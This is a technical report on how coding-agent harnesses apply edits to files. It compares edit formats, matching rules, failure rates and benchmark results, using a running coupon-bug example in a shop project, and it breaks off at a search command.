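Hu and colleagues also counted two other kinds of waste: writing nearly identical test scripts and rerunning the same tests on unchanged code. Together, the three kinds made up 7% of the cost in Claude Code and 21% to 23% in mini-SWE-agent. A tool that searches by program structure did not reliably help and raised the cost by up to 28%. When the researchers added short instructions on avoiding these habits to the agents' prompts, the cost fell by 8% to 42%.

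### Excerpts that no longer match the file

An excerpt in the history shows the file as it was when the agent read it. If the agent then adds a check to `checkout/total.py`, the earlier excerpt still shows the old code, and its line numbers below the check are wrong. A user, a formatting program or a second agent can also change the file without the change appearing in the history. An edit based on the old text may then fail.

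Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) demonstrate the problem in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, using an OpenHands agent on a small shop project of their own. The agent read that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowered the minimum to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answered that an order of 60 did not qualify.

The effect was measured with 40 tasks adapted from a question-answering benchmark rather than a programming one. Each task began with a false fact in a file. As soon as the agent had read the file, the test program restored the true fact, and the agent then had to answer a question that depended on it. The agents could search and read files but had no shell. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

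| Model | Old text left in the history | Short alert that the file changed | Agent must view the change before answering | Old text updated or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 correctly when the files never changed, so the errors came from the outdated text. The test forced a change in every task, so it doesn't measure how often these errors happen in ordinary work. The alert had only a modest effect, and harnesses that rely on one may still see these errors because a model can receive the notice and not reread the file.

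The last column shows the researchers' own system, Concord, which records the file each excerpt came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects the excerpt in the history, or removes it and tells the agent to read the file again. It used about half as many tokens as the method that made the agent view the change. That comparison doesn't price cached input separately, and correcting an old excerpt makes the model reprocess everything after it, just as hiding one does.

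## How does an agent change a file without rewriting it?

A coding agent sends a short edit, and the harness applies it to the file. The notation for these edits is called an edit format. In most formats, the model sends a copy of some of the old code along with the new code, and the harness searches the file for the old code. In others, the model gives a line number or function name. The text, number or name that marks where the edit goes is called the edit's anchor.

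Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. *Diff* compares the old code *C* with the new code *C′* and produces an edit, and *Patch* applies the edit to the old code, so that

Patch(*C*, Diff(*C*, *C′*)) = *C′*

A program such as Git has both versions of a file, so it can compute Diff exactly. A model has only the old version, or part of it, and has to write the edit directly. Patch is still an ordinary program, so one miscopied character can make it reject an edit that would have fixed the bug.

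### One repair in seven formats

The shop's tests require `validate_coupon` to return `None` for an expired coupon, so the agent repairs `checkout/total.py` instead. Suppose that file has 300 lines. The agent has to replace line 212,

```
        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
```

with these two lines:

```
        if coupon:
            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
```

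The function sets `discount` to 0 at the start, so a customer with an expired coupon now pays the full price.

The most direct method is to send the whole file again with the change in it. The harness doesn't have to find any old text in the file, so the edit can't fail on a mismatch, but the harness also saves any accidental changes to other lines. Models also sometimes write a placeholder comment in place of unchanged code, and a harness that saved this text literally would delete the code. Some harnesses therefore limit the tool that writes whole files. OpenDev's version won't overwrite an existing file and directs the agent to its edit tool.

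In a search/replace edit, the model quotes the old text and gives the new text:

```
old_str:
        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
new_str:
        if coupon:
            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
```

The model has to copy the old line exactly, including the eight spaces at the start.

A unified diff, the format Git prints, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. It usually includes three unchanged lines on each side as context:

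```
@@ -209,7 +209,8 @@
     discount = 0
     if code:
         coupon = validate_coupon(code)
-        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
+        if coupon:
+            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
     return subtotal - discount
 
 
```

The first line means that this hunk, or continuous changed region, covers seven lines of the old file, starting at line 209, and eight lines of the new one. A model must get these numbers right as well as the code. Cheng and colleagues found that models struggle with the numbers even when the code they read has numbered lines.

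OpenAI's `apply_patch` notation, also called V4A, keeps the plus and minus signs and drops the numbers:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: checkout/total.py
@@ def order_total(basket, code):
     if code:
         coupon = validate_coupon(code)
-        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
+        if coupon:
+            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
     return subtotal - discount
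*** End Patch
```

*The V4A Diff Format* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted a format that locates each edit by matching the surrounding code, because formats that depend on absolute line numbers break. Docs.rs' *apply patch.rs*, the source code of one implementation, treats the text after `@@` as optional additional context. A patch can also create, delete or rename files. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the harness reports each operation to the model as completed or failed, with a short message if it failed.

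A line-range edit gives the first and last line to replace, here 212 and 212, and the new text. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes an agent with two such tools, one of which also checks the syntax of the resulting file. The model doesn't have to copy any old code, but the numbers must still be correct when the harness applies the edit. Suppose a colleague adds an import at the top of `checkout/total.py` after the agent has read it. The call to `validate_coupon` moves from line 211 to line 212, and the harness replaces that call:

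```
    if code:
        if coupon:
            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
```

This is valid Python, so a syntax check would not catch it, but checkout now crashes for every customer who enters a coupon. This is a silent failure, in which the harness applies an edit in the wrong place without reporting an error. In a clean failure, the harness refuses the edit and returns an error, so the model can try again. An agent's own edits shift the line numbers too. OpenDev's renaming tool avoids this problem by changing each file from the bottom up.

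Hashline, a format that _can1357, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposes, adds a check to the line number. When the model reads a file, the harness tags each line with a short hash of its content:

```
211:7c|        coupon = validate_coupon(code)
212:e4|        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
213:0b|    return subtotal - discount
```

The model then sends an edit to replace `212:e4`. If the colleague's import has moved the lines, the new line 212 will almost certainly have a different hash, and the harness will refuse the edit. Two hexadecimal digits allow 256 possible tags, so a different line would have the same tag about once in 256 cases. The model only has to copy the tag, but the tags add a few tokens to every line it reads.

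The last method replaces a named part of the program. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that parses the file into a syntax tree, which records its classes, functions and statements. The model names a node of the tree, such as `order_total`, and sends new code for it. The tool finds the node, adjusts the new code's indentation and checks the syntax of the result before saving. It rejects the edit if the name doesn't exist or the new code is malformed.

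For the coupon repair, the model would resend the whole function, which is only eight lines after the change. A similar tool in OpenDev keeps the function's signature and replaces only its body. Named edits save the most text when a model deletes code. To remove one 44-line function, a text-based agent had to quote all 44 lines, while the CodeStruct command was about two lines long.

The token counts in this table are estimates. They leave out the file path and tool name, which every format needs in some form.

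| Format | What the model must copy exactly | How the harness finds the place | What it refuses | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The 299 unchanged lines | It replaces everything | Nothing, unless it forbids overwriting | 3,000 |
| Search/replace | The old line | Searches for the quoted text | Text that is missing or not unique | 30 |
| Unified diff | The old line, six context lines and the line numbers | Goes to the line number and compares the text | Context that doesn't match | 80 |
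| `apply_patch` | The old line and its context | Searches for those lines | Lines it can't find | 70 |
| Line range | Two line numbers | Counts lines | A line that doesn't exist, sometimes invalid syntax | 25 |
| Hashline | The line's tag | Goes to the line and compares the hash | A tag that doesn't match | 25 |
| Named function | The function's name and its six unchanged lines | Looks up the name in the syntax tree | An unknown name or invalid syntax | 65 |

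A search/replace edit is shorter than a whole-file rewrite only when it quotes less than half of the file. Suppose a file has *N* lines and the model quotes *q* of them, replacing *a* lines with *b* new ones and keeping the rest as context. The edit takes *q* lines of old text and *q* − *a* + *b* lines of new text, while rewriting the file takes *N* − *a* + *b* lines. The edit is therefore shorter only when 2*q* < *N*. Cheng and colleagues trained models to choose between the two forms by giving them the shorter one for each example.

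### The rule of exactly one match

OpenHands and Anthropic's editor tool follow essentially the same steps for a search/replace edit. In outline:

```
def str_replace(path, old_str, new_str):
    text = read(path)
    n = text.count(old_str)
    if n == 0:
        return "Error: no match"
    if n > 1:
        return f"Error: {n} matches, add context"
    write(path, text.replace(old_str, new_str))
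    return "Replaced in one place"
```

The harness searches the current file on disk, not the excerpt in the model's history, and changes the file only if the old text occurs exactly once. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* recommends this check to developers and gives a standard reply for each outcome. If the text occurs several times, the reply gives the number of matches and asks for more context. The specification of OpenHands' editor, reprinted in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), also requires the old text to occur exactly once.

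For the coupon repair, the count is one, because the text `coupon.percent` appears nowhere else in the shop program. If the model quoted only `if code:`, and two other functions in the file began with that test, the harness would find three matches and reject the edit. The model could then add the next line, `coupon = validate_coupon(code)`, to its quotation. Cheng and colleagues automate this when they prepare training examples. They start with the changed lines and add one line above and one below until the text is unique in the file.

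Matches are counted by comparing characters, not whole lines, so quoting `discount = 0` would also match the beginning of `discount = 0.05`. This lets a model quote part of a line, but a short quotation can match unintended places.

The rule exists because the harness can't determine which of several identical passages the model meant. Some harnesses make the edit anyway. Roo Code's `edit` tool changes only the first match by default, while two of its other tools change every match. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) describes a training setup that also takes the first match, because refusing would make every short quotation fail. Its developers warn that this can silently change the wrong passage, and say that rejecting ambiguous quotations would be more robust.

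Sometimes every match needs to change, for example when a variable is renamed. OpenCode's edit tool has a `replaceAll` option for this, as *AT-AT* (2026) notes. Without that option, the tool rejects an edit if the quoted text matches in several places.

Even when the text an agent quotes matches only one place in the file, the code around it may have changed since the agent read it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that therefore refuses any edit to a file that the agent has not read in full or that has changed since. OpenDev also compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering*. They found that OpenCode's prompt includes a warning that editing a file without reading it will cause an error, but that the code contains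 no such check.

After saving the file, a harness can also report errors in the code. Bui explains that OpenDev notifies the language server, waits up to three seconds and adds up to 20 errors to the tool's result. If the agent had misspelled `coupon` in its repair, it could see the error before running any tests.

### Loose matching

Models often make small mistakes when they copy code, such as dropping spaces at the end of a line, changing the indentation or reconstructing a line from memory. OpenDev's first edit tool tried an exact match and then a match that ignored surrounding spaces, and this two-step matching was its largest source of "content not found" errors. The tool now tries nine kinds of match in order and stops at the first that works.

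| Attempt | What may differ between the quotation and the file |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact match | Nothing |
| 2. Trimmed line ends | Spaces at the ends of lines |
| 3. First and last lines | The lines in between, within limits |
| 4. Normalized whitespace | The number of spaces anywhere |
| 5. Flexible indentation | Spaces at the start of lines, and blank lines |
| 6. Normalized escapes | A line break or tab that the model wrote as `\n` or `\t` |
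| 7. Trimmed boundaries | Extra space before or after the whole quotation |
| 8. First and last non-empty lines | The lines in between, with a stricter limit |
| 9. Line by line, across all occurrences | Spaces around each line |

The third and eighth attempts tolerate the most, because they can accept a quotation that contains wrong code. Suppose the model misremembers a function's name and quotes this:

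```
    if code:
        coupon = find_coupon(code)
        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
    return subtotal - discount
```

The first two attempts fail because `find_coupon` isn't in the file. The third looks for a passage that starts with `if code:` and ends with `return subtotal - discount`, and scores how similar the lines in between are. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters that match and *T* is the total length of the two texts. The real line with `validate_coupon` has 30 characters, the misremembered one has 26, and 24 characters match, so this line scores 2 · 24 / 56, or 0.86. The third attempt requires only 0.3 when choosing among several passages, and the eighth requires 0.5.

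The harness then replaces the file's real lines with the model's new ones, so the misquotation does no harm by itself. But if the model repeated `find_coupon` in its new text, the program now calls a function that doesn't exist. A harness that required an exact match would have rejected the edit, and the agent would probably have reread the file. The language server may catch this mistake, but not a wrong number or a reversed comparison.

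OpenDev still refuses an edit if the match is not unique, and its chain of attempts resembles those of other agents. OpenCode's chain also has nine attempts, and its source comments credit the agents Cline and Gemini CLI. The comments in Hermes, another open-source agent, credit OpenCode. After three failures, Hermes advises the model to rewrite the whole file. Gemini CLI's last resort, asking a language model to correct the failed quotation, is more expensive.

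Other harnesses tolerate fewer differences. Pi ignores trailing spaces and variants of certain characters, such as curly and straight quotation marks, but it never accepts text that is merely similar. Aider, an older open-source agent, can handle changes in indentation by rewriting each line's indentation as the difference from the line before. A block that the model moved four spaces to the left therefore still matches, and Aider restores the original indentation afterward.

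Between April and July 2026, Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, replaced its search/replace tool with one that requires an exact, unique match, like Claude Code's. Barbaste and colleagues interpret this change as a sign that stronger models need less tolerance for inexact matches. The evidence is weak, because the older tool had never applied an edit based on an inexact match. It used similarity only to suggest the closest passage in its error messages.

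### Models that merge the edit

A harness can also give the job of applying the edit to a second model. The main model writes a rough draft, with a comment in place of unchanged code:

```
def order_total(basket, code):
    # ... existing code ...
        coupon = validate_coupon(code)
        if coupon:
            discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
    return subtotal - discount
```

The main model drafts the change, then a merge model, also called an apply model, reads the draft and the current file and writes out the complete new file. The main model doesn't need to quote the existing text exactly or give a line number.

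Cursor made this method popular. Cursor's *instant apply* describes an early version from 2024, in which a frontier model planned the change in a chat and a smaller, 70-billion-parameter model applied it. The smaller model still had to write every line of the file, so it had to be fast. It produced about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly 13 times as fast as ordinary generation with Llama-3-70b. At that speed, the 3,000 tokens of `checkout/total.py` would take three seconds.

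The speed came from a technique called speculative edits. A language model normally generates one token at a time, but it can check a long run of proposed tokens in a single pass. Most of the new file will match the old one, so the server proposes the old text. Fireworks AI, which ran the merge model for Cursor, says the server accepts the proposal up to the first token where the model would have written something else, then generates normally. For the coupon repair, the server could accept the first 211 lines this way.

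Morph, a startup, sells a merge model to other developers. Its founder reported that the model runs at more than 4,500 tokens per second, and said that Cursor's models were not available to outsiders (bhaktatejas922, *Launch HN*).

Cursor's description is two years old, so its current agent may apply edits differently. A more recent survey of edit tools by _can1357 still lists the 70-billion-parameter model as Cursor's method, but it draws on Cursor's own blog. The survey also quotes Cursor as saying that full rewrites worked better than diffs for files under 400 lines, which would include `checkout/total.py`.

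A merge model has no check like the match count in search/replace editing. If it puts a change in the wrong function, it still returns a complete file, and the harness has no error to report. An editor subagent keeps the match check. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), the main agent describes the change in words and a subagent edits the file. *ChainSWE* (2026) prints the prompt for a subagent of this kind, which receives the file and the instruction and must answer with search/replace edits whose old text is exact and unique. A program can reject edits that don't match, but if the subagent leaves the old text empty, the new text replaces the whole file.

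### Content, position or name

Apart from whole-file rewrites, which need no anchor, the formats fall into groups according to what their anchor refers to.

| Anchor | Formats | Unaffected by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Search/replace, `apply_patch` | Lines added or removed elsewhere in the file | The model miscopies the text, or the text is not unique |
| Position | Line range | Repeated text | Lines shift, and the edit lands in the wrong place |
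| Position, checked against content | Unified diff, hashline | Repeated text, if no lines have shifted | Lines shift, and the harness usually refuses the edit |
| Name | Replacement of a function or syntax node | Reformatting, or a move within the file | Someone renames the function, or changes its body after the agent has read it |

Cheng and colleagues count the unified diff as a position format because the patch program in their tests located edits by line number and ignored the context. Ordinary patch programs also compare the context, so the table puts the unified diff with hashline. Cheng and colleagues also designed formats in which the model rewrites a whole block or function. These are content formats because the harness still finds the place to edit by searching for the old text.

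An edit anchored to a name can overwrite changes the agent hasn't seen. If a colleague adds a minimum charge to `order_total` while the agent is working, and the agent then replaces the function by name, the colleague's change is erased without an error. A search/replace edit that quotes only line 212 would leave the new code alone. A harness can guard against accidental overwrites by checking whether the file has changed since the agent read it.

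Most harnesses use content anchors, which locate an edit by the content of the file. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, ten edit code, and nine of those use content anchors. The tenth, mini-SWE-agent, has no edit tool, so the model uses shell commands such as `sed`, which can select lines by number or by pattern. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) also finds that harnesses have converged on quoted text, and attributes this to developers independently discovering that models write line numbers and unified diffs less reliably.

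Harnesses still differ in how the model writes the quotation, partly because models are trained on different formats. Anthropic builds the definition of its editor tool into Claude, and OpenAI's models are trained to write `apply_patch` operations, so developers don't have to describe either tool's parameters. OpenCode therefore gives GPT models `apply_patch` and most others a search/replace tool. Aider has 13 edit formats and selects one for each model.

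## How often do edits fail, and how much does the format matter?

Published failure rates for edits run from about one in eight to one in two. Models fail most often when they have to write a format that their training did not cover. Changing the format can greatly improve a weak model's results. With strong models, it often lowers the cost more than it raises the number of tasks solved.

### Sixteen models and three formats

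In February 2026 Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains a coding agent, tested sixteen models with three edit formats: OpenAI's `apply_patch` notation, search/replace, and Bölük's own hashline. For each of 180 tasks, a program planted a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a deleted early return, in a random file from React, a large JavaScript project. The agent received a plain description that named the function at fault, and it passed if the repaired file matched the original after formatting. Each model tried every task three times per format.

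Patches gave the worst results for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved about 12 tasks (6.7%) with patches and about 123 (68.3%) after a change of format. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer tokens after switching formats because it stopped repeatedly retrying failed edits.

A score of 6.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well that model repairs code. Format failures can also spoil tests of other things. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared ways of giving models review comments on R programs. On large files, Gemma 3 never produced an edit block and Llama 3.1 mostly wrote malformed ones, so their results showed only that they could not handle the format.

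Most of the large gains in Bölük's test came from abandoning patches. Hashline's lead over search/replace was smaller. It matched or beat search/replace for most models but did worse for a few. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5 points (nine of 180 tasks) above its best result without it.

The tasks were also much easier than ordinary work, because the agent didn't have to search the project and most repairs changed a line or two. Bölük spent about $300 on the benchmark, or roughly one cent for each of its 25,920 runs. A correct repair that differed from the original code counted as a failure. The benchmark tested a format that Bölük had designed, so an independent result is stronger evidence.

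One small comparison, nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*, planted similar bugs in Python, TypeScript and Rust projects and ran three models on 20 tasks per language, giving each model one attempt per task. The table adds up the three models' results.

| Language | Solved with search/replace | Solved with hashline |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

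Hashline did worse in Python and about the same elsewhere. nwyin suspects that Python's reliance on indentation makes line-based edits more error-prone. The results may also disagree because Bölük's harness, according to nwyin, passed language server errors back to the model so it could correct itself, while nwyin's did not. The hashline runs were also older than the search/replace runs, and each cell had 20 tasks, so a single task moves a score by five points.

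Results varied more between models than between formats. With search/replace, Gemini 3 Flash solved 54 of its 60 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini solved 37.

nwyin also examined 134 search/replace edits, of which 20 failed. In about 11 of the failures, the model had quoted code that was nowhere in the file. In about eight, it had copied the line numbers from the harness's display into the quotation. Only one failed because of spaces at the end of a line. Nwyin's harness could forgive stray spaces, but that tolerance never came into play. A harness could strip copied line numbers with a few lines of code, but invented text gives it nothing to match.

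### Edits that land in the wrong place

These benchmarks tested whether a model could write a working edit. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the next step, whether the harness puts the edit in the right place.

Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 real Python files and wrote out the correct result of each before applying it. That made it possible to sort every outcome as a success, a clean failure or a silent failure. Althoubi then changed the files' indentation, or added or deleted lines above the target, before applying the edits.

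| Method | Correct, file unaltered | Correct, file altered | Silent failures, file altered | Silent failures, edits in several parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search/replace | 100% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Search/replace, ignoring whitespace | 100% | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Loose search/replace | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

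When a file's lines had shifted by one, edits by line number corrupted the file in 99.1% of cases and produced no error. Exact search/replace never changed the wrong code, but it rejected most edits to altered files, because even a change in indentation stops the quoted text from matching.

Loose matching correctly applied nearly all the edits that exact matching rejected, but it put 2.3% of them in the wrong place. On edits with several parts, the rate of these silent failures rose to 39.3%, because each part quotes less text and a short quotation resembles more places in the file. Loose matching rejected none of these edits, so none of its mistakes produced an error.

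Edits that replaced a function by name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time, even in unaltered files, because several functions had the same name. The shop program's forty `apply` methods would cause the same problem. CodeStruct, the syntax-based tool, lets the model put the class name before the method name.

The results also depend on what the harness does when several matches are equally good. When Althoubi had exact search/replace take the first match instead of refusing, as Roo Code's `edit` tool does, silent failures rose from 0 to 2.0%.

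Althoubi constructed the edits and the alterations, and collected only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid. The percentages therefore measure what happens once a file has changed, but not how often files change. A harness that refuses to edit any file that has changed since the agent read it would catch shifts caused by other people. It might still miss shifts caused by the agent's own earlier edits if it treats each edit as a fresh reading.

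### Refusing and guessing

A rejected edit adds a step or two, since the agent has to reread the file and try again. A misplaced edit may add no steps if a test catches it at once, or many if the agent has to trace the cause of a new failure. If no test covers the damaged code, the bug reaches the user.

To limit these mistakes, Althoubi wrote a program called Robust-Apply. It rejects very short quotations, then looks for a single match that is exact or differs only in whitespace. If it finds none, it accepts the closest text only if that text scores at least 0.90 out of 1 for similarity and beats the next best by 0.20. Across 8,320 trials it misplaced one edit, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for loose matching.

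These figures give a rough rule for choosing between the two. Let *r* be the cost of a refusal and *w* the cost of a misplaced edit. On single edits to altered files, loose matching costs 0.023 · *w* per edit on average and Robust-Apply costs about 0.49 · *r*. Guessing is cheaper as long as

*w* / *r* < 0.49 / 0.023 ≈ 21

On edits with several parts, loose matching has an expected loss of 0.393 · *w*, where *w* is the number of refusals that would do as much harm as one misplaced edit. Even refusing every edit would therefore be better once *w* exceeds about 2.5. The proportion of files that change doesn't affect either threshold, because both methods apply every search/replace edit correctly to unchanged files.

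An agent that runs a good test suite after each change can risk guessing where an individual edit belongs. The shop's tests, for example, would probably catch a misplaced change to `checkout/total.py`. In a project with few tests, it is better to reject an edit when its location is uncertain. Althoubi similarly warns against loose matching when nothing checks the result afterward.

Some search/replace edits will be rejected however well the model writes. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to derive edits from known answers, and 11 of 97 still failed because the search text occurred more than once. Unified diffs avoided this problem but used 17% to 64% more tokens.

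### Editing by function instead of by text

Kim and colleagues built CodeStruct and tested it on SWE-bench Verified with six models. They compared it with SWE-agent, which had ordinary text tools and a map of each project's functions. CodeStruct replaced both the reading and editing tools.

| Model | Solved, text tools | Solved, CodeStruct | Change in cost | Edit errors per task, text tools | Edit errors per task, CodeStruct |
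|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.5% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32.6% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.1% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.4% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.1% | 14.2 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 made 88% fewer edit errors but solved only six more tasks out of 500, which could be chance. An agent that gets an error message usually tries again and succeeds, so most failed edits cost money but don't prevent the agent from solving the task. Qwen3-Coder had a more substantial gain, solving 25 more tasks.

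GPT-5-nano more than doubled its score with CodeStruct. It submitted no change on 233 of the 500 tasks with text tools, but on only 36 with CodeStruct. It made slightly more edit errors with CodeStruct because it kept trying instead of giving up, and the extra attempts raised the cost. Qwen3-8B also submitted empty answers less often but solved no more tasks, so a better format helped only where the model had worked out a correct fix.

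The error counts are rough. Kim and colleagues searched the logs for a tool's name followed by "error" or "fail". They found no messages about missing or duplicated text, so the counts don't establish that inexact quotation caused the failures.

The table also combines the effects of two new tools. To separate them, Kim and colleagues removed one at a time and reran two of the models. These are the results for GPT-5-mini over all 500 tasks:

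| Tools | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text tools only | 60.4% | $150.97 |
| Structured reading, text editing | 60.6% | $141.22 |
| Text reading, structured editing | 56.8% | $109.46 |
| Structured reading and editing | 62.0% | $101.83 |

Structured editing accounted for most of the savings, but agents solved fewer tasks with it alone than with plain text tools. With Qwen3-32B, by contrast, structured editing saved no money but raised the share of tasks solved from 12.8% to 16.0%. Kim and colleagues think that versions with one tool removed may perform worse than they should, because the agent's instructions no longer suit the tools it has.

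On CodeAssistBench, a set of 135 programming requests in seven languages, all six models scored higher with CodeStruct, but four of them gained only one task. The researchers work for Amazon, whose coding product Kiro also edits by syntax. In Kiro's own example, adding a function to a TypeScript file takes 96 tokens instead of 361, but an example chosen by the vendor may not be typical.

### Diffs that follow the code's structure

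Cheng and colleagues trained small models separately on several formats, including their own diffs that rewrite whole blocks or functions. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four sets of Python tasks:

| Format | Solved |
|---|---|
| Line-number diff, no context | 14.1% |
| Unified diff with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| Quoted text, as short as possible | 45.7% |
| Quoted text, at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
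| Whole blocks | 56.0% |
| Whole functions | 57.3% |
| Complete program | 57.1% |

Showing the model numbered lines raised the unified diff's score to only 37.7%. Cheng and colleagues' patch program, which ignored the context, applied almost all the line-number diffs without reporting errors, but an automatic code checker then found extensive damage in the results. Models wrote these edits themselves, so the result supports Althoubi's finding on constructed edits.

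The scores rise as the model writes longer and more complete pieces of code. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on well-formed programs, which makes disconnected fragments unnatural to write. But longer pieces use more tokens. On 80 tasks with programs of more than 300 tokens, a model trained to choose the shorter of a whole-function diff and a full rewrite solved 40.7%, about the same as full rewrites at 39.8%. It used 26% fewer tokens than full rewrites, and Cheng and colleagues put the saving at more than 30% for longer code.

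Three hundred tokens is only about thirty lines. In a 3,000-token file such as `checkout/total.py`, the saving should be much larger, though the tests contained few programs of that size. The researchers also fine-tuned every model they compared, the largest with 14 billion parameters. When they gave stronger models a few examples instead of fine-tuning them, the models chose poorly between diffs and full rewrites.

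### An editor that changes the file on saving

Some failures come from the editor rather than the format or the model. Sweep sells a coding agent for JetBrains editors, and its *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* describes one such failure. By default, these editors remove trailing spaces whenever they save a file, while Claude tends to put spaces on blank lines inside a function.

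Suppose the agent adds a function to `billing/coupons.py` with four spaces on a blank line, and the editor removes them when it saves the file. The agent's history still contains the version with the spaces, so when the agent later quotes that function in an edit, the text doesn't match the file. The harness rejects the edit, and the agent has to read the file again.

Sweep reports that about 13% of its search/replace edits failed, compared with less than 1% of file reads and searches. In 77% of the failed edits, the harness couldn't find the quoted code in the file. Sweep's harness now removes extra spaces from Claude's code before inserting it and makes the same correction in the agent's history, so that the history matches the file. The error rate fell to 8%.

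The explanation is sound, but the figures should be treated with caution because Sweep does not say how many edits it counted or whether anything else changed at the same time. The post also ends by promoting Sweep's product. Nwyin's tests had only one failure from trailing spaces, which does not contradict Sweep's account because those tests had no JetBrains editor to change the files. A harness that ignores trailing spaces would also have prevented the problem, without changing the history.

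### The format a model learned in training

Bölük points out that Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 had never learned OpenAI's notation, which explains Grok 4's trouble with patches. More training can also make a model worse at formats that resemble its own but differ in detail.

Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found edits that failed because of their format in the open-source agent Pi. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that do not exist, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte. Older Claude models did not make this mistake.

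The fault appeared only in some long sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a problem. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's recorded session, in which about 20% of Opus 4.8's edits failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate.

Ronacher attributes the extra fields to Anthropic training its newer models in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old text, one new text and an optional setting for replacing every match. It also accepts alternative field names and silently drops unknown ones. If the model was rewarded whenever the task succeeded, the training would have done little to discourage extra fields. When the model uses Pi's tool, it may then try to fill in an optional field that isn't there and make up a name for it.

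Anthropic has not published how it trains its models on tools, so this is a guess. It fits the evidence, since the invented names varied so much and the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested, which learned a different tool, did not show the fault. Ronacher did not test Fable, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's strict mode for tool calls removed the fault in Ronacher's runs. In this mode, the server appears to limit each token to those the tool's definition allows, instead of leaving the harness to check the call after the model has written it. Once the model finishes the new text, it can close the entry but cannot begin a third field. Strict mode can't correct a misquoted line, because any string is valid for `oldText`. Anthropic also limits how complex a tool's definition can be in this mode.

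Pi could instead drop unknown fields, as Claude Code does, but that would also be guessing. Dropping `requireUnique` is harmless in a tool that always requires a unique match, but dropping a field such as `matchCase` might discard a setting that matters to the edit.

Willison (2026) asked in *Better Models*, a comment on Ronacher's post, whether independent harnesses should include several edit tools and give each model the one it handles best. Some already do. Barbaste and colleagues found three in OpenHands: a search/replace editor, `apply_patch` and a tool adapted from Gemini CLI.

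Improving the edit tools helps less when the model is strong and the format is familiar. *AT-AT*, a paper from Netflix, used a program to study records of past runs and rewrite OpenCode's tools, including the ones for editing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the program had not seen, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 49.3% to 51.4%.

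## Why does repetitive code cause failures?

Coding agents identify code mostly by its text, so they have trouble when the same text appears in several places. A search may return matches that look alike, the harness may reject an edit because the quoted text is not unique, or the agent may fix a bug in one copy and leave it in the others. Ambiguous searches and rejected edits usually add a few steps. A missed copy is more serious because the tests that confirm the fix may never run that copy. Agents also create more duplicates by reimplementing functions that a project already has.

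### Six matches for one search

Suppose the shop later adds six payment handlers to `checkout/total.py`, below the repaired `order_total`. A programmer wrote the first one and copied it five times, changing only the names. This is the handler for bank transfers:

```
def pay_by_transfer(order, code):
    coupon = validate_coupon(code)
    discount = coupon.percent / 100
    amount = order.total * (1 - discount)
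    return charge_transfer(order, amount)
```

Six payment handlers cover bank transfers, cards, PayPal, gift cards, instalments and invoices. All six crash on an expired coupon because `validate_coupon` still returns `None`. When a customer reports that a bank transfer failed, the agent searches for the line that reads the discount percentage.

```
$ rg -n "discount = coupon\.percent"
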